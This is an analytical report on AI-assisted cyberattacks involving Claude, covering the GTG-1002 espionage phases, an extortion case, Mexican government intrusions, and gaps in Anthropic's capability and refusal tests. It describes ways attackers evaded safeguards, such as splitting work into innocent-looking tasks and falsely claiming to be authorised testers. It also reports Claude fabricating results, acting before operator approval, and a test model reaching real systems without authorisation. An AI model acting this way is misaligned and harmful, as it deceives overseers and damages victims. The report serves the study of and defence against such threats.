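Anthropic's two accounts of this case differ in emphasis. In August, it wrote that Claude had made tactical and strategic decisions, including how best to penetrate a network. In November, contrasting the case with GTG-1002, it wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop". Both could be accurate if Claude proposed each step and the criminal decided whether to take it, but someone who read only the August report could easily overestimate Claude's independence.

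The documents reproduced in the August report do not help settle this, because Anthropic labelled the instruction file, the summary of a completed attack and the ransom notes as simulated examples. One of them lists "complete authentication database extracted" among the achievements, but that line is an illustration and not evidence about a real victim.

### The espionage campaign in six phases

Before Claude started work, GTG-1002's operators built what Anthropic called the framework, a harness around Claude Code. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein of Anthropic said this was the most difficult part of the system and needed the most human labour. The framework connected Claude to network scanners, password crackers and other freely available security tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard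 for linking AI models to outside software.

Anthropic divided the campaign into six phases. In the first, an operator entered a target, and the framework set Claude to work on several targets in parallel. Anthropic described Claude's role in this phase as minimal.

In the second phase, reconnaissance, Claude catalogued each target's systems, examined how users logged in and looked for possible weaknesses, while keeping the targets separate. In one of the successful intrusions, it mapped the internal network across several address ranges and identified the databases. Elsewhere it listed hundreds of services. Anthropic wrote that people gave no guidance during this work, but Klein told CyberScoop that a person reviewed Claude's list of systems before it began testing for weaknesses.

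In the third phase, Claude looked for flaws and tested them. In Anthropic's timed example, Claude scanned a target, found a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests on the outsider's behalf, researched it, wrote an attack and confirmed that it would work. The operator read Claude's report and approved the next step. Claude then used the attack to enter the network and explored what it could reach. Claude's work took one to four hours, and the operator's took two to ten minutes.

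In that example, Claude tried the flaw on the live system before the operator gave approval. The operator decided whether the intrusion should go ahead, but Claude had begun to probe the target's defences without asking.

In the fourth phase, Claude collected passwords and certificates inside the network, tried them on other internal systems and worked out which accounts could access which services. People reviewed the credentials and authorised access to the most sensitive systems.

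Anthropic saw the most autonomy in the fifth phase, data collection. At one technology company, Claude searched databases, extracted their contents and sorted the material by its value to an intelligence service. In a second timed example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and analysing a database, while the operator spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the findings and approving what to take. Anthropic lists nine steps for Claude in this example, including creating a hidden account for later access. The operator appears only at the end. If the list follows the order of events, Claude created the account without separate approval.

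The sixth phase was documentation, though it ran through the whole campaign. Claude kept records of the systems, credentials and data it had found, so operators could resume after an interruption or take over from a colleague. Anthropic found signs that the group later passed its access to other teams.

Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic validated a handful of successful intrusions but has not published an exact number. VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* put the number at four out of 30, or 13%, without naming a source. Other accounts do not clearly distinguish targets from victims. CyberScoop opened its article by reporting that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, which contradicts Anthropic. *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of attacks, lists activities from reconnaissance to data theft "at approximately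 30 entities", although only a few targets can have lost data.

### Results that Claude invented

Claude often gave GTG-1002's operators false information. Anthropic wrote in its November report that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Logan Graham of Anthropic told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Claude also reported successes that had not happened. Neither account includes an error rate. Graham described invented results in general as frequent, while the report used "frequently" only for overstated findings.

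Some of these errors are easy to catch. A false password fails at the first login, and the group's software could have tested passwords automatically. But someone has to know the subject or look it up to judge whether a document is secret or already public. If Claude flagged 40 documents as valuable and an analyst needed three minutes to check each one (both figures are invented), the check would take two hours, far more than the five to 20 minutes of review in Anthropic's database example. Either the operators checked very little in such cases, or they did it where Anthropic could not see.

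The false reports also complicate the investigation, because Anthropic worked largely from records of Claude's activity, which include Claude's claims of success. A count based on those claims alone would have been too high, which may be why Anthropic gave only the number of intrusions it had validated. It did not describe the 17 organisations in the extortion case as validated. Its account of that case mentions no invented results, though it would be surprising if the problem had appeared only in September.

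Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggested that invented results might explain why so few intrusions succeeded. This is plausible but hard to test, because well-defended targets would produce the same outcome and Anthropic did not say at which phase most attempts ended.

### What the 80 to 90% measures

Anthropic's best-known finding is that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in the espionage campaign. The company has described that work in four different ways.

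| Source | What Claude did 80 to 90% of |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, full report | All tactical work |
| Anthropic, summary post | The campaign |
| Graham's written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security | The campaign's tasks |
| Graham's spoken testimony at the same hearing | The work that previously required humans |

These wordings describe different quantities. A share of tasks depends on how finely the work is divided, and GTG-1002's framework divided it very finely. A share of the work that people used to do is an estimate of saved labour. "Tactical work" excludes strategy, which the operators kept for themselves, while the summary's "the campaign" covers everything. The full report's wording is the most careful of the four and probably the closest to what Anthropic's evidence can support.

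None of the four can easily include the work of building the framework. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the attacks on all the targets took 600 hours of work and Claude did 510 of them, or 85%. If people had spent another 400 hours building the framework, Claude's share of the whole project would be 51%. That share would rise if the group reused the framework in later campaigns.

Anthropic published no calculation deriving the 80% figure from the pace, volume and pattern of requests. The peak rate was too fast for a person to have typed each instruction. Claude also took in far more data than it produced as text, which suggests that it was sorting stolen material rather than explaining things to a human reader. This is good evidence that the group had automated the work, but it does not show why the figure should be 80% rather than 60% or 95%.

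The timed examples suggest that Claude did a larger share of the work than Anthropic's overall estimate, which put the human part at 10 to 20% of the total effort. If the operator's shorter times go with Claude's shorter times, and the longer with the longer, the operator accounted for about 3 to 5% of the working time in both examples. People may have spent the rest of their time on other tasks, such as choosing targets and checking results, or Anthropic may have picked examples in which Claude needed unusually little help.

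Graham also gave the committee Anthropic's "preliminary estimate" that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human manager. If all 11 are counted equally, Claude's share of the work was about 91%, roughly in line with the other figure. Both estimates come from the same company and the same records, so their agreement adds little evidence for either.

It is also uncertain how much of the automation was Claude's. In one sentence of the November report, Claude breaks complex attacks into small tasks, but in the next paragraph the framework's own logic tracks the attack, decides when to change phases and combines the results. Ordinary software can do those things without a language model. If the framework did most of the coordination, Claude was mainly carrying out short, well-defined jobs. Coordinating the attack would have required Claude to plan a long operation, which is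 a much more demanding skill.

Anthropic has marked one correction, which concerns the speed of the campaign. Its summary post of 13 November first gave the rate as thousands of requests per second. A day later, Anthropic changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a rate roughly a thousand times lower. At three requests per second, a burst of 5,000 would last less than half an hour. The corrected rate still points to automation, because no person works that fast, but the original error made the attack look far larger than it was.

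### What outside experts disputed

The most common complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that other organisations can search for in their own systems. Reports on intrusions usually include them. Murray pointed out that without them, potential victims had no way to check whether the group had attacked them too. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* added that the company had not named any of the security tools involved.

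Klein replied in the CyberScoop interview that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to give them to the general public. This answers part of the complaint, because some defenders received the data, but it does not help outsiders verify the report.

Published indicators, such as a list of addresses, could have confirmed that a campaign took place and perhaps linked it to a known group, but they could not have shown how independently Claude had worked. In a post that CyberScoop quoted, Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked which tasks AI had really accelerated, where the model had invented results and how often people had to intervene. Anthropic might reasonably withhold the attackers' prompts, which others could copy, but the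 number of human interventions or the proportion of reported credentials that worked would be of little use to an attacker.

Anthropic presented the 90% figure as the share of the work that Claude did. Some experts doubted that Claude could have done what Anthropic described. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, treated the figure as a success rate, asking in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) why models would give attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when other users got flattery, refusals and nonsense. But a model can do 90% of the work on 30 intrusions and still fail in most of them, as happened in this campaign.

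Murray was less skeptical. He was not surprised that Claude Code could handle many of the tasks in an intrusion, because they resemble programming, but he was wary of any suggestion that it had done them more reliably than usual. Anthropic's own account of the invented results is consistent with that wariness.

Another objection was that the AI had added little. The independent researcher Kevin Beaumont said in an online security forum that the attackers were not inventing anything new. Ars Technica quoted him and compared AI with older hacking toolkits, which were useful but did not make attackers much more capable. It also asked whether the group might have broken into more organisations with traditional methods. Anthropic accepted that the techniques were familiar but argued that AI increased the speed and scale of the attacks. Outsiders cannot judge that claim properly without knowing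 what a similar group achieves in two weeks without AI.

The sharpest attack came from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence, The Stack reported. Anthropic does have reasons to present AI as powerful and itself as vigilant, so it makes sense to discount its most dramatic phrases. But these motives are not evidence that the events did not happen, and the report contains admissions that a purely promotional document would have left out, such as the false credentials and the small number of successes.

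Klein's reply partly agreed with the critics. The November report had called the campaign the first documented case of a cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". Klein told CyberScoop that it was the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen, but "not fully automatic or fully agentic", and that its main effect was to let a human operator do far more. The reporter counted at least four points in Anthropic's diagram where a person checked Claude's output or sent it back to work, which matches the four to six decisions per target in the summary post. People were involved briefly but regularly, so "minimal" is a better description of the time they spent than of the control they had.

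Whether the Chinese state was responsible has no bearing on what Claude did. Anthropic expressed high confidence that the group was linked to the state, citing the group's targets, network infrastructure and behaviour. Klein said that the operators took weekends off and that he could not disclose all the evidence. Graham later described their office hours and holidays to Congress. MITRE uses the weaker phrase "likely China nexus". Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it was odd for such a group to choose a closely monitored American model, and speculated that it wanted to be noticed. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that the country does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

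### Other cases involving Claude

In another case from the August report, a seller in the UK whom Anthropic labelled GTG-5004 used Claude to develop ransomware and offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200, depending on the package. Anthropic judged that this person could not have written the encryption or the parts that evade security software without AI. Buyers would carry out the attacks themselves, so the case shows Claude adding to a person's skill rather than acting autonomously. Anthropic reported no confirmed victims. The earliest advertisement it reproduced dates from 17 January 2025, before the release of Sonnet 3.7, so any help Claude gave with the version advertised then came from an older model.

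The other case was a nine-month espionage campaign against Vietnam by a group whose behaviour Anthropic considered consistent with Chinese state hacking. The group used Claude in 12 of the 14 tactics in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which sorts attackers' actions by purpose. Claude wrote scanning tools, helped crack passwords and planned movement through networks. The group appears to have compromised large telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural management systems. It is very probably the unnamed actor in Anthropic's post on cyber defence, which described an attack on telecommunications infrastructure in almost the same words.

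The count of 12 tactics out of 14 measures breadth, so a group that asked Claude one question about each tactic would score as highly as one that left all the work to it. Anthropic described Claude's role in the Vietnam campaign as adviser, programmer and analyst, which implies that people carried out the attacks. The campaign must also have begun by late November 2024, so much of it took place before the Claude 4 models existed.

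A third case came to light later. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes Bissa Scanner, a platform for breaking into vulnerable websites in bulk. It had been running since September 2025 and had more than 900 confirmed compromises. The platform carried out the break-ins, while its operator used Claude Code to read and repair the platform's code and to pick out the most valuable access. The only Claude version Check Point names is Sonnet 4.6, which is newer than any model discussed here, so the operator may have started using Claude well after the operation began.

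### The intrusions into Mexican government bodies

The break-ins at Mexican government agencies that became public in February 2026 began in December 2025. The Israeli security firm Gambit Security, which uncovered them, found that the attackers started with the federal tax authority that month, according to Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*. Check Point Research dates the campaign from late December to mid-February, so most of it took place in 2026.

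The attackers used Claude Code to advance the intrusions and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data. Paganini, writing in March, counted ten affected agencies and a financial institution, but Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, which drew on Gambit's fuller technical report of 10 April, counted nine agencies. Live Science attributed the attack to a small group, while Check Point attributed it to a single operator. An entry in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) notes that the Mexican authorities issued a denial.

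The evidence is better than in either of Anthropic's cases because researchers recovered the attackers' records from servers the attackers had used. Check Point Research reports 1,088 prompts from the attackers and 5,317 commands carried out by AI over 34 sessions. That is about five commands per prompt and 32 prompts per session, so a person was guiding the work closely.

These numbers also show that a percentage reveals little about autonomy. If each prompt and each command counts as one action, AI performed 83% of the actions in the Mexican campaign. That is within Anthropic's range for GTG-1002, even though the Mexican attacker typed more than a thousand instructions and GTG-1002's operators supposedly made a few decisions for each target. There is no sign that Anthropic counted this way, but without knowing its method, we can't rule out that a similar choice of units shaped its figure.

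Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has tracked related activity as late as June 2026. It cites Gambit's report for the use of Claude and GPT-4.1 in the February activity, so it is not an independent source on that point.

The case makes Anthropic's earlier accounts more believable, because recovered records show that attackers can use Claude Code throughout a long series of real intrusions, but it cannot confirm any details of those accounts. Sonnet 4.5 had been available for almost three months when the Mexican campaign began, so the campaign's results may reflect a stronger model than the one GTG-1002 had.

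### How well the main facts are established

In the table below, "confirmed" means anyone can check the claim or a second party has published its own evidence for it. "Asserted" means the claim depends on one party's evidence, even if many others have repeated it.

| Fact | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 used Claude Code to steal data for extortion | Asserted | Anthropic's records |
| It affected at least 17 organisations | Asserted | Anthropic, which added "potentially" |
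| Who obtained the initial access, and whether any victim paid | Unknown | |
| GTG-1002 used Claude Code against about 30 targets | Asserted | Anthropic's records; the critics quoted here mostly disputed the autonomy, not the use |
| A handful of those intrusions succeeded | Asserted | Anthropic's validation; victims not named |
| The Chinese state sponsored the group | Asserted | Anthropic; part of the evidence withheld |
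| People built the framework and approved the main steps | Asserted | Consistent across Anthropic's report, testimony and interviews |
| Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work | Asserted | Anthropic's estimate; no published method |
| Claude invented some results | Asserted | Anthropic, against its own commercial interest |
| How often it did so | Unknown | |
| Anthropic's first summary greatly overstated the request rate | Confirmed | Correction of 14 November 2025 |
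| The Mexican intrusions began in December 2025 and involved Claude | Asserted | Records that Gambit recovered; the authorities issued a denial |

The single "confirmed" entry concerns a mistake in a blog post, not something that happened on a victim's network. Anthropic could examine the prompts but saw little of the targets. Security companies often have the opposite kind of evidence. Volexity, for example, reported in October 2025 that a group it linked to China was probably using language models, and it published indicators, as The Stack noted. Volexity could examine what reached the targets but not the prompts, so it had to infer the use of AI from the pace and variety of the attacks and from decisions that made no sense. A victim of GTG-1002 could supply the missing evidence from the target's side by publishing its own logs.

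## Matching the steps of the campaigns to the tests

If the assessments measured the wrong skills, many of Claude's actions in the campaigns should have no close match among the published tests. The table below lists eight steps from the two campaigns and the nearest test to each in Anthropic's cards from February to September 2025.

| Step | Nearest published test | How close | What went unscored |
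|---|---|---|---|
| Wide scanning | Network challenges and ranges, which include reconnaissance | Partial | Searching thousands of systems on the internet and picking victims |
| Web exploitation | Web challenges | Close | False findings on sites with no flaw |
| Internal mapping | Ranges of 25 to 50 machines | Close | Coping with active defenders |
| Use of stolen credentials | Ranges where a login found on one machine opens another | Close | How often the model claimed that a useless login worked |
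| Disguising tools | Reverse-engineering challenges | Distant | Whether an altered program gets past antivirus software |
| Sorting stolen data | Share of critical assets obtained on the ranges | Distant | Judging what the data is worth, and to whom |
| Working many targets at once | None | No match | Targets handled per operator, and mix-ups between them |
| Resuming over days | CyberGym runs that continue from a summary | Distant | Accuracy of notes over several days, and handover to another person |

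Reverse engineering is one of the distant matches. It means understanding a compiled program, while the GTG-2002 extortionist wanted Claude to change programs so that antivirus software would not recognise them. Anthropic knew that this skill could matter, since it wrote in September that a surge in small attacks would sometimes require fairly sophisticated malicious code, but it did not score the skill separately.

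On the ranges, a model got credit for obtaining assets the testers had marked as critical, whereas the extortionist's Claude had to work out which of thousands of records would frighten a victim into paying. The forensics challenges, in which a model reconstructs events from logs and files, may be closer to that task, but Anthropic published no scores for them.

The CyberGym runs tested a small part of a model's ability to resume work. When a model had used 180,000 tokens, Anthropic's harness summarised the work so far and let the model continue from the summary, up to ten times. But each run covered only one flaw in one program. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, according to Anthropic, Claude kept track of whole intrusions across sessions spanning several days.

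### Web exploitation

The web challenges match the web attack in Anthropic's timed example from the espionage campaign well, because both require finding a flaw and writing a working attack. Both Claude 4 models solved most of these challenges in May. Anthropic had rated 11 of the 15 as easy. Opus 4 solved all 11 of those, and Sonnet 4 solved 10.

Anthropic also said in May that this skill mattered because web applications offer large-scale cybercrime more openings than anything else, and because attackers can rehearse an attack on their own copy of the software and lose little if it fails. It expected models to help both novices who cannot interpret a scanner's output and experts working on complicated attacks.

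For this step, the assessment measured the right skill, and the models scored well. The scores did not change the verdict because it concerned the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic used web challenges mainly to assess lesser crimes such as ransomware.

Even this close match is imperfect, because every CTF contains a flaw and the solver knows it. Suppose an attacker points a model at 100 websites, ten of which have a flaw it could exploit. The model finds eight of the ten but also reports a flaw on 18 of the 90 sites without one. This model would score 80% on a set of CTFs, but only eight of its 26 reports on the websites (31%) would be right, and someone would have to check them all.

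Claude overstated its findings to GTG-1002's operators. Their software reduced this problem by checking whether an attack had made the target's server respond, which filters out many reported flaws that don't exist. A test that included websites without flaws would have measured how often Claude reported false ones and how much such a filter helped.

### Many targets at once

Anthropic's threat models covered parallel operations and a sharp rise in small attacks, but none of its published tests had a model or a person work on several targets at once.

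A developer needs such a test because multiplying what one copy of a model can do by the number of copies accounts only for the computing. Each additional target also takes some of the operator's attention, which does not multiply in the same way.

In the first timed example from the espionage campaign, Claude worked 24 to 30 times as long as the operator, and in the second, 18 to 24 times as long. These ranges come from comparing the shorter times with each other and the longer times with each other. At these ratios, an operator who moved from one target to the next without a pause could have supervised roughly 18 to 30 intrusions at once. The real number was probably lower, since the operators also had other work to do.

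This ratio is a better measure of the danger of a campaign like GTG-1002 than any score for a single puzzle, but readers cannot work it out from the cards because no operator took part in the tests. To measure it, a tester could have a security professional direct the model against several ranges for a day and record how many they broke into, how many minutes each range took, and whether the model confused one network with another. Anthropic had nine ranges by September, so it already had much of what this test would need.

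### How a test differs from an operation

A CTF has one flag, so a solver who completes most of the steps but doesn't reach it scores nothing. But an intruder can often use a partial result. Someone who never reaches a company's database may still get a staff list and a working password, which they can sell or use in the next attempt. When Sonnet 4 found the flaw in one of Irregular's websites but did not finish the attack, the run counted as a failure, even though an attacker could have continued from that point. The ranges were a better measure of partial success, because Anthropic also recorded what share of the assets a model obtained.

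Anthropic's scores come from models working alone, whereas people corrected Claude in both campaigns. Small corrections can have a large effect on a long task. If a model has a 70% chance of completing each of six stages, it completes the whole sequence about 12% of the time. If an operator corrects half of the failures, the chance per stage rises to 85% and the chance of completing the sequence rises to about 38%.

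How many of a model's failures an operator can correct depends on the task. Irregular thought that a person could quickly fix many of the Claude 4 models' mistakes, but when UK AISI gave the upgraded Sonnet 3.5 hints on three tasks in 2024, it still completed none of them. Help probably makes the most difference when the model can almost complete the task by itself.

Testers also include hard challenges on purpose, while some attackers, like the extortionist, can pick easy targets from a wide scan. If one VPN gateway in 200 had an easily exploited weakness (an invented figure), a scan of 4,000 would find 20 easy targets, enough for the whole campaign. For such an attacker, the most relevant scores are on easy challenges, where both Claude 4 models solved more than 70%. GTG-1002 had less choice of targets because its operators wanted particular organisations for their intelligence value, which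 may be one reason most of its attempts failed.

Difficulty ratings such as SOLVE describe one problem at a time, so they cannot account for a large amount of easy work. In an example from the Sonnet 4.5 card, the model had caused 197 crashes in various programs while working on CyberGym, and someone had to identify the serious ones. Anthropic estimated that this would take a person between one and a half and ten days. Sonnet 4.5 developed a way to do it in about three hours, refined it over roughly 30 rounds, and picked out six promising cases. Sorting a stolen database also requires sustained work through many items, but Anthropic presented the crash sorting as an example of defensive work and did not score it.

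### Uplift trials

To measure uplift, researchers have to compare people who have the model with similar people who do not. Anthropic has run human uplift trials in biology, reporting one on acquiring bioweapons in the May 2025 card and one on virology in the card for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. Neither card includes a controlled human trial for hacking, nor do the cards for Sonnet 4.5 and the later Sonnet 4.6.

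Anthropic also estimated uplift in AI research more simply, by asking 18 of its technical staff how much Opus 4.5 had helped them. Nine said it had at least doubled their productivity. The card includes no similar survey of security specialists. Such a survey would have been weaker evidence than a trial, because people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them, but it would have addressed the question that the CTFs left open.

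A cyber trial needs participants who resemble the attackers in the threat model, such as people with little skill if the threat is more ransomware, or experts if the threat is from states. The researchers assign them at random to work with or without the model. The group without it must still have the internet and ordinary security tools, or the researchers will credit the model with help that a search engine could have given. Both groups attack the same simulated targets for the same length of time. The researchers should decide in advance what they will count, such as machines taken over or hours per intrusion. They also have to decide whether participants get a model that refuses harmful requests, since a trial with refusals measures the effect of the safeguards as well as how much the model helps.

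Researchers have done this on a useful scale in biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. Access to the models raised the share of correct answers from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The study's headline figure, "4.16 times more accurate", is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). It compares the two groups' odds of a right answer, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. On one virology test, the average score was 0.277 with the models and 0.051 without.

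The same study found that novices with a model often did about as well as the model alone, or better. If this also holds for hacking, a model's solo scores are a fair guide to what a beginner could do with it, but a poorer guide to how much it would help an expert, who can divide the work and take over where the model is weak.

The closest equivalent for hacking, *Beyond Automation* (2026), came out more than a year after the campaigns. It is a controlled study of penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission. The researchers recruited 40 people, matched them in pairs mainly by experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair access to Claude Code, while the other could not use any language model. Claude Code ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model, rather than on Claude. The researchers also ran the same AI set-up autonomously on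 the same targets with the same budget, which separates what the model can do alone from what it adds to a person. Two experts rated the severity of 128 findings on a five-level scale, and a third helped settle disagreements.

This design would suit an assessment of Claude well, but the study is not evidence about Claude's abilities. The researchers chose their model partly because it supported authorised testing without frequent safety interruptions. The study's small size is also a limitation. If, in a trial with 20 people in each group, six succeed without the model and 12 succeed with it, the success rate doubles from 30% to 60%. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 59 percentage points, so a developer could not tell whether the uplift was trivial or very large.

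At least one developer was already combining automated tests with human studies in 2025. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, published that July, describes a cyber assessment that used sets of security questions, 40 public CTFs and "expert, human-in-the-loop studies". Such studies can show what a skilled person gets out of a model, but measuring uplift also requires a comparison group without the model.

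### Refusal tests

Testers usually measure what a model can do, in capability tests, separately from whether it will agree to do it, in refusal tests. Anthropic has called it standard to run cyber evaluations without the safeguards that come with its released models. The evidence on whether Claude would have refused the attackers is therefore mostly in other parts of the cards, not in the chapters on cyber capability.

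For the May card, Anthropic gave the models coding tools and three sets of requests: 150 that its rules clearly prohibited, 50 that were borderline and 50 that were harmless. Averaged over the three sets, the safety score was 88% for Opus 4, 90% for Sonnet 4 and 85% for Sonnet 3.7. Because the sets included harmless requests, these scores are not simply refusal rates. Anthropic wrote that further training and monitoring brought the scores of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 close to 100%.

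In September, Anthropic reported results for the 150 prohibited requests alone. Sonnet 4.5 failed on two of them, and Sonnet 4's score of 89.3% implies that it failed on 16. Anthropic also tested the models inside Claude Code, with openly malicious requests and with innocent-sounding requests about files that contained malicious code. In November, Anthropic reported a harder Claude Code test, in which it ran each of 49 malicious prompts ten times.

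| Test | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 prohibited coding requests | 89.3% | 96.0% | 98.7% |
| Claude Code, openly malicious requests | 80.0% (98.9%) | Not reported | 95.6% (100%) |
| Claude Code, malicious code hidden in files | 77.0% (95.3%) | Not reported | 52.4% (96.3%) |
| Claude Code, 49 malicious prompts | Not reported | 48.2% (84.3%) | 63.1% (95.1%) |

The figures in brackets are the scores when Claude Code had extra standing instructions and a reminder to check whether a file is malicious. Anthropic was already using both in the public version in September, so these figures are closer to what an attacker would have faced.

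Opus 4.1 is one of the main candidates for the model used in the espionage campaign. It refused 96% of the older coding requests in the first row, but in the last row it refused only 48% of the newer Claude Code prompts without the additions and 84% with them. An attacker can also retry a refused prompt. If each attempt were independent, a prompt that the model refuses 84% of the time would get through at least once in five tries more than half the time. In practice, a model may refuse some prompts every time and others hardly ever.

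A model could score 100% for refusing malicious prompts and still carry out many of the tasks in an intrusion like GTG-1002's, because the group's software passed Claude small tasks that each looked legitimate by itself. In the November test, Anthropic counted it as correct for Claude to help with network reconnaissance tools, website vulnerability tests and data from penetration tests, because honest security workers need such help. Opus 4.1 successfully handled 98.5% of the prompts in this permitted category, which also included harmless ones.

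To catch this, a refusal test would have to follow a whole series of requests and measure whether the model or a monitoring system notices what they add up to. A test of the extortionist's method would need to put a false claim of being an authorised tester in the file of standing instructions, as the extortionist did. The refusal examples in the September and November cards are single requests, and none comes with standing instructions containing such a claim.

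### The case that the tests were relevant

Defenders of CTFs can reply that a test does not have to resemble an attack to be useful. A model that cannot exploit even an easy web flaw cannot run a campaign that depends on such flaws, so a low score would be reassuring. A high score does not prove that the model could run the campaign, which may require other skills that the model lacks.

This reasoning depends on choosing skills that attackers need. Anthropic treated binary exploitation as one of these because real systems use complex software, receive frequent updates and resist repeated attempts. But in the intrusions that Anthropic later described in detail, Claude got in through a web flaw and moved around with stolen credentials, so binary exploitation was evidently not required for every successful intrusion. It may have played some part elsewhere, since the group's toolkit included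 programs for analysing binaries.

The ranges are a better defence of the assessments. *Incalmo* (2025), the paper on the harness Anthropic used, criticises existing CTF benchmarks for covering isolated puzzles and attacks on single machines. Anthropic used networks with many machines, which tested reconnaissance, movement with stolen logins and data removal in one continuous task. Those stages closely match what Claude did inside the networks of GTG-1002's victims.

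Sonnet 3.7 had already done well on the ranges with the harness in February, so Anthropic cannot have overlooked movement through networks. Whether Anthropic gave the later models enough help to show their full ability on the ranges is a separate question about elicitation.

The claim that the assessments measured something else is therefore right about the size of the campaigns but mostly wrong about the break-ins. Nobody could have predicted from the published scores that a few operators might handle 30 targets, or that one criminal might extort 17 organisations. But a careful reader of the May card could have expected Claude to exploit ordinary web flaws, and the February range results made it plausible that Claude, with the right software around it, could move through a poorly defended network.

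### What Anthropic changed from November 2025

Most of the changes that Anthropic explicitly linked to the campaigns were to how it monitors for misuse. After the extortion case, Anthropic began developing a classifier for that type of activity and added another detection method. After the espionage campaign, it improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping ways to detect autonomous attacks early.

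Anthropic's capability tests changed more slowly. The Opus 4.5 card came out in November, within two weeks of the public disclosure of GTG-1002. In the card's cyber chapter, Anthropic cited both campaigns and wrote that, as models improved, it might have to "reconsider the appropriate assessments we perform". This is the clearest link Anthropic made between the campaigns and its tests, but it described a change only as possible.

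Anthropic stopped using "ASL-3" and "ASL-4" as names for levels of cyber danger, though it kept similar threat models. It also explained why hacking still had no formal threshold. Its policy defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and Anthropic was very unsure whether a cyberattack could cause that much harm. This definition excludes a surge of small ransomware attacks, whatever their total cost.

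The tests were largely the same. Anthropic described the same five scored categories of challenge, again allowed 30 attempts, and again found no "catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain". Some of the text was out of date. Anthropic repeated its sentence from May about a Claude model solving a network challenge unaided for the first time, although by November this was no longer a first. It also described 58 challenges, but the captions to its charts add up to 50.

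The Opus 4.5 card no longer reported range scores, though Anthropic still called network challenges and ranges its key indicators of catastrophic risk. It therefore gave readers less evidence about the kind of work ranges test than the Sonnet 4.5 card had two months earlier, even though a campaign had already involved such work. CAISI and UK AISI both tested Opus 4.5 for cyber risks before its release, but the card contains none of their findings.

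The refusal tests improved more. Anthropic acknowledged that its set of 150 coding requests had become too easy, since Opus 4.5 refused all of them, and said it was working on harder ones. On the new Claude Code test, Opus 4.5 refused 77.8% of malicious prompts without the additions and 97.4% with them. Anthropic had already upgraded this test for an earlier model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so it was not solely a response to the November disclosure.

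By February 2026, the capability tests had become too easy as well. According to Anthropic's card for Sonnet 4.6, the model solved 45 of 49 challenges, including every web and network challenge, and all the Cybench challenges Anthropic ran when it had 30 attempts. The card quotes the Opus 4.6 card, in which Anthropic wrote that it could "no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". Anthropic promised harder evaluations and closer monitoring for cyber misuse because of the high scores, and did not mention the campaigns there.

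The cyber sections of the Sonnet 4.6 card also contain no conclusion like the earlier one that a model lacked catastrophic capabilities. Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 and referred readers to the Opus 4.6 card for the threat models. It arranged no government testing before release because it did not consider Sonnet 4.6 a frontier model.

In July 2026, while reviewing transcripts of its cyber evaluations, Anthropic found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but according to Anthropic, the environment was misconfigured. The incidents are evidence that a model can use the skills measured in tests against live systems without an attacker directing it. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR,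 an organisation that evaluates AI models, with access to the transcripts and Anthropic's staff.

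## Testing whether capability was underestimated

The argument that Anthropic's assessors underestimated Claude has four premises and a conclusion:

1. In September 2025, the assessors judged that Sonnet 4.5 could not run mostly autonomous cyber operations.
2. Earlier that month, an older Claude model did most of the tactical work in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign.
3. Sonnet 4.5 could do whatever the older model did.
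4. A model that does most of the tactical work in such a campaign is running a mostly autonomous operation.
5. Therefore Sonnet 4.5 could run mostly autonomous operations, and the assessors missed an ability that was already present.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

The claim about the assessors' judgement is based on the red-teamers' remark and the failures on five simulated networks. Anthropic took those failures as a sign of a critical gap in "mostly-autonomous end-to-end cyber operations". The term "end-to-end" is important here, and it appears only in the statement about the networks.

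The claim that Claude did most of the tactical work depends on Anthropic's estimate of 80 to 90%, and Anthropic has not published how it made that estimate. But the argument would still hold if the true share were 60%, because it requires only that Claude did most of the work.

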